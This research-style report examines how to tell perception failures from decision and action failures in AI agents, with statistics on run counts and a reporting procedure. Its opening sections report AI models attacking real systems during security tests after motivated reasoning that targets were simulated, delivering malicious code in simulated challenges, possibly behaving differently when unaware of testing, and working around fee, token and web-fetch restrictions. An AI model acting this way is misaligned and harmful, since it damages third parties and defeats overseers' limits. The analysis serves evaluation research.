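When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the person was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking otherwise. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers' projects also contain. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. The one-sided errors are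 weaker evidence for this than they seem. The person was real, so bad arguments would mostly support the wrong answer even if the model had no such motive.

If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, though, the case doesn't fit neatly under either perception or decision. In the linear control problem, the best estimate does not depend on the cost function, but Mythos 5's goal seems to have influenced its estimate. The agent's false belief would count as degraded perception, since it misread what it had received, but it would have misread it because of what it was trying to do, so giving such an agent better information may achieve little.

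In the replay, the researchers told the model that it was on the real internet, but they simulated every tool result, so a model that suspected a simulation would have been right. They do not think this undermines their main findings on Mythos 5. They excluded GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, from the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often.

The result also depends on which question the models are asked. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was whether the person was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly attacked despite answering correctly.

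In four other incidents, the models had received false information about their situation from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This is degraded perception caused by the testers. It may not fully explain the incidents, because Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning in its incident to be biased towards treating its targets as simulated. A short database entry could describe both these incidents and AISI's as AI agents attacking real systems during a security test.

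### When a blocked action looks like restraint

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The two scores of zero may have different causes. When GPT-5.5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as steps it could not complete or expected to fail. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the obstacles were removed, so its score partly reflects a reduced ability to act. Opus 5.5's score looks more like a good decision, but newer Anthropic models more often recognise that they are being tested, and may act differently when they do not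 recognise a test.

### Working around a refusal

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers four kinds of less serious incidents: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The last two explicitly involve working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

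This seems to conflict with the RetryRealistic experiment, where most permission denials ended in an honest report of failure. But DeepSeek-V4 usually reached the right answer once the researchers let it change the permissions. An agent that reports failure because it can't get around a refusal might still work around one when it can.

Anthropic's report describes only cases where something went wrong, while the experiment counted every run. Because the report leaves out the times when Claude met a restriction and stopped, it can't show how often Claude works around restrictions.

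The same behaviour can also count as a success in one setting and a failure in the other. RetryRealistic gave credit for reaching the right answer by another route, which is sensible when a database is locked or a server has timed out. But a fee or a required token is a deliberate restriction. In both cases the agent receives a clear signal that its action is blocked, so what matters is whether it treats the obstacle as a fault to overcome or a limit to respect. An incident record would need to state which kind of obstacle it was and whether the agent had enough information to tell.

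## When separating the two changes a decision, and what it costs

Finding the cause of a failure takes extra runs, better logs and people's time. It is worth doing only if the answer would change what someone does. People who argue for it usually have a particular decision in mind.

### Decisions that depend on the cause

The most common of these decisions is what to repair. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that merging different causes of failure directs engineering effort towards the wrong component. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found a case where this could have happened. They studied a program that captioned photographs by detecting objects and activities, generating possible captions and ranking them. Its designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking. When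 online workers corrected the output of one step at a time, correcting the ranking improved the results by 27%, correcting the detections by 18%, and correcting the generated captions by 3%.

Improving one component does not always improve the result, though. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the caption got worse, because the caption generator assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption that mentioned a person instead.

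A diagnosis can also help an agent succeed on a second attempt. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, restarted failed OSWorld runs just before the mistake. With an automatic diagnosis, the agent completed 43 of 144 tasks, compared with 20 without one. But the diagnosis included a suggested correction, which may have helped more than knowing the type of error. In a separate test, the diagnosing models correctly identified both the step and the type of error in fewer than 20% of these runs.

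The cause of failures can also affect where to deploy an agent. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,910 short tasks with web controls such as date pickers and sliders. In one mode, the agent saw only a screenshot and clicked by coordinates. In another, it also received a text list of the page's elements and selected them by identifier. Moderate clutter lowered average success by 14.3 points in the screenshot mode but by only 0.2 points with the list. GPT-5.4 did better with screenshots on uncluttered pages (86.1% against 81.6%) and better with the list on cluttered ones (82.3% against 72.6%), so the better mode for it depends on how cluttered the pages will be.

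The same results show that a score may not hold when the interface changes. With the list, GPT-5 mini scored 83.1% and GPT-5.4 mini scored 79.1%. With screenshots alone, GPT-5 mini fell to 48.9%, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 77.1%. The two modes differ in both what the agent sees and how it acts, so this comparison does not identify the cause. A third mode, which drew numbered labels on the screenshot, raised GPT-5 mini's score to 78.5% without the text list. Its main difficulty with plain screenshots was therefore probably pointing at targets, although the labels also showed which elements it could use.

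Changing how an observation is presented can change a model's preferred action, even when the information stays the same. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), reversing the order of the fields in an observation changed a model's preferred action in about half of all states, though the best action stayed the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures robustness to such changes separately from robustness to tool faults.

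Engineers also choose safeguards based on the cause of a failure. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method described by Thomas (2020), analysts ask why a controller's model of the system might be wrong, why its rules might fail to prevent a danger, and why a command might not take effect. The valve monitor added to reactors after Three Mile Island, for example, addresses only the first of these problems.

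Companies may also need to know whose part failed. Product Law Perspective (2026) advises businesses to map their suppliers, including component manufacturers, to see where liability may fall under a new EU directive. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, exclude information such as the content of an e-book. So it may matter whether a robot's software misread a manual or the manual was wrong. But several companies can be liable for the same damage, so an injured person may not have to identify the faulty part. The cause could then matter mainly when the companies divide the cost.

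### Networks with no boundary between seeing and acting

Diagnosis is easiest in a modular system, where separate programs handle perception, planning and control. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the ability to pinpoint a malfunctioning module as part of the main advantage of such systems. A network trained end to end has no perception module to inspect or replace. However, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that a perception module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, leaving out context that could help the planner.

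Researchers can still experiment on an end-to-end network. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to read object positions from a VLA's internal activations. When the camera or the robot's starting position changed, the VLA often reached for a place memorised in training, even though its activations still contained the object's position. The researchers used the probe to detect failed grasps and redirect the arm, which raised the success rate from 69.6% to 74.1% across a range of disturbances.

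A network may not use the information that a probe can extract from it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests this more directly by blocking pathways inside another VLA, π0.5. Visual information about the target guided the arm, but a separate pathway from the instruction to the movement overrode it and sent the arm to the object's old location. In this report's terms, this is closer to a decision error than to degraded perception.

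Engineers cannot check an end-to-end system part by part because it has no modules, but they can still run experiments on it. Even users of a commercial model, who usually cannot access its activations, can change its inputs and what happens to its commands.

### Judging by outcomes

Passengers and regulators may care only whether a self-driving car crashes. Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers "regardless of fault". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports the company's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an independent comparison covering about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'.

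This objection is right for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, because the city does not need to know whether good perception or good braking prevented the crashes. But the comparison takes millions of miles and applies only to the roads and software that produced it. A developer who has just changed the perception software needs an answer sooner. Waymo itself describes a safety review that goes beyond performance data. Dong and colleagues call the success rate "the right top-line metric" but point out that engineers cannot use it to decide where to focus their effort.

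### Agents that choose what to see

An agent's actions partly determine what it sees, which control theorists call the dual effect. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an agent had to create a folder, but the command to do so was not visible on screen. The agent instead pressed a shortcut that toggled the bookmarks bar. Showing it the command or improving its search for the command could have prevented the failure.

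Checking what the agent recognised does not fully separate perception failures from action failures either. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation test, records whether a model names an obstacle correctly and whether its planned movement succeeds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B named the obstacle but still failed in 23.3% of runs. The paper warns that these failures cannot be attributed to action alone, since a model can recognise an obstacle but misjudge where it is.

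Nushi and colleagues propose testing repairs together as well as separately, as in the two-by-two design, so developers can still study entangled systems. But the objection still applies to assigning perception a single percentage of the blame.

### When most failures are bad decisions

Decision errors may outnumber both perception and action failures. In the *CUADebug* data, Zhang and colleagues attribute 110 of 204 failed runs to reasoning and control. Dong and colleagues examined 122 genuine failures on five benchmarks and attributed 35.2% to planning, 39.3% to checking results and responding to feedback, and 13.9% to execution and grounding. Dividing all these failures between perception and action would mislabel many of them. The objection is therefore valid against a two-way split, but reporting decision errors separately would address it.

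The size of that third category is uncertain. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues count this as a feedback failure, but the agent could have misread the page, or read it correctly and kept clicking. Their two language model judges agreed only moderately on such diagnoses (0.41 after correcting for chance).

*HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether models can control a simulated body, concludes that perception is not the bottleneck. In one breakdown, the model ignored a visible target in 23% of failures. In many of the others, it misjudged its own position and, for example, stopped too far away or sat where there was no seat. If the images showed how far away the model was and it misread them, those failures would also count as degraded perception in this report.

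### How many runs it takes

The number of runs per condition, *n*, depends mainly on the smallest effect δ that the evaluator wants to detect:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

*V* is the variance of the comparison with one run per condition. The usual choices are a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ (the power). These give *z* values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84.

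A pass-or-fail run has a variance of 0.25 if the success rate is near 50%. The difference between two conditions has twice that variance, so detecting a 10-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392 independent runs per condition. An interaction combines four success rates, so its variance is 1, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes 784 runs per condition, or 3,136 across all four. A 5-point interaction would take four times as many.

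Many decisions do not require an estimate of the interaction between perception and action. A warehouse operator who can replace a robot's camera but not its gripper only needs to compare the old camera with the new one, which takes 784 runs in total.

Running the same tasks in every condition lowers these numbers, because differences in difficulty between tasks partly cancel out when the evaluator compares each task's results across conditions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that separates variation between tasks from chance variation between runs of the same task.

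Suppose that the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Of the variance of 0.25, 1/12 then comes from differences between tasks and 1/6 from chance. If a task's success rates in any two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Extending Miller's formula to four conditions gives:

| Design | Tasks, 10-point difference | Total runs | Tasks, 10-point interaction | Total runs |
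|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 784 | 784 | 3,136 | 3,136 |
| Same tasks, one run per condition | 327 | 654 | 654 | 2,616 |
| Same tasks, five runs per condition | 118 | 1,180 | 236 | 4,720 |

Repeating each task takes more runs in total but requires fewer tasks, which helps when a benchmark is small. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator using the 316 OSWorld tasks from Choi and colleagues could detect an interaction as small as about 14 points by running each task once per condition, or about 9 points by running each task five times per condition.

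*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test for comparing pass-or-fail results on the same tasks under two conditions. The test excludes tasks that had the same result in both conditions and checks whether the rest changed more often in one direction than the other.

Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Tasks that share an app or a customer could cause the same problem.

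The price depends on the task. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) estimates that another round of its experiment, with 675 game runs and some coding and checks, would cost about $5,200, or at most $8 per run. At that rate, 3,136 runs would cost about $24,000. Evaluating every version of the software ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the study's cost.

### A minimal reporting procedure

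An evaluator who needs the split could report it in seven steps:

1. Name the decision that depends on the result and the smallest effect that would change it. Calculate the number of runs before starting.
2. Define where the agent ends, what it sees and how it acts. State which failures will count as degraded perception, degraded actuation and decision errors.
3. Check the failed runs for faulty tasks and scoring. Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the recorded failures in their audit were wrong, either because the scoring rejected a valid result or because the task was broken.
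4. Run the same tasks in the four conditions of the two-by-two design. Keep the agent the same, and report whether it knew about any fault and whether the fault was loud or silent. If only one repair is possible, two conditions are enough.
5. Publish the success rate in every condition, the interaction and their confidence intervals. Add a percentage for perception or action only if the interaction is small enough not to affect the decision.
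6. Label the remaining failures, allowing several labels per run and an "unclear" label. *OSReward* (2026) has ready-made labels for perception, action, reasoning and memory errors, and for failures the agent did not cause. Report how often independent labellers agreed, and how many tasks could have produced each kind of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of why this last figure matters. In a set of safety tests, 84.9% of successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services, but so did the attacks in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs.
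7. Release the screenshots, tool inputs and outputs, and times of each action. If the analysis uses replays, compare their steps with the original run as well as their scores. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replay test, the final grade never changed, even when the restored copies took a different course.

A success rate alone is enough to choose between finished agents for a known job if the test used the same interface and conditions as the job and nobody plans to repair the agent or add safeguards. An airline could use it to choose between two booking agents if the test included the stale records and lost updates that occur in its own system. To find out why the chosen agent books the wrong flights, the airline needs at least the comparison that tests the repair it is considering.
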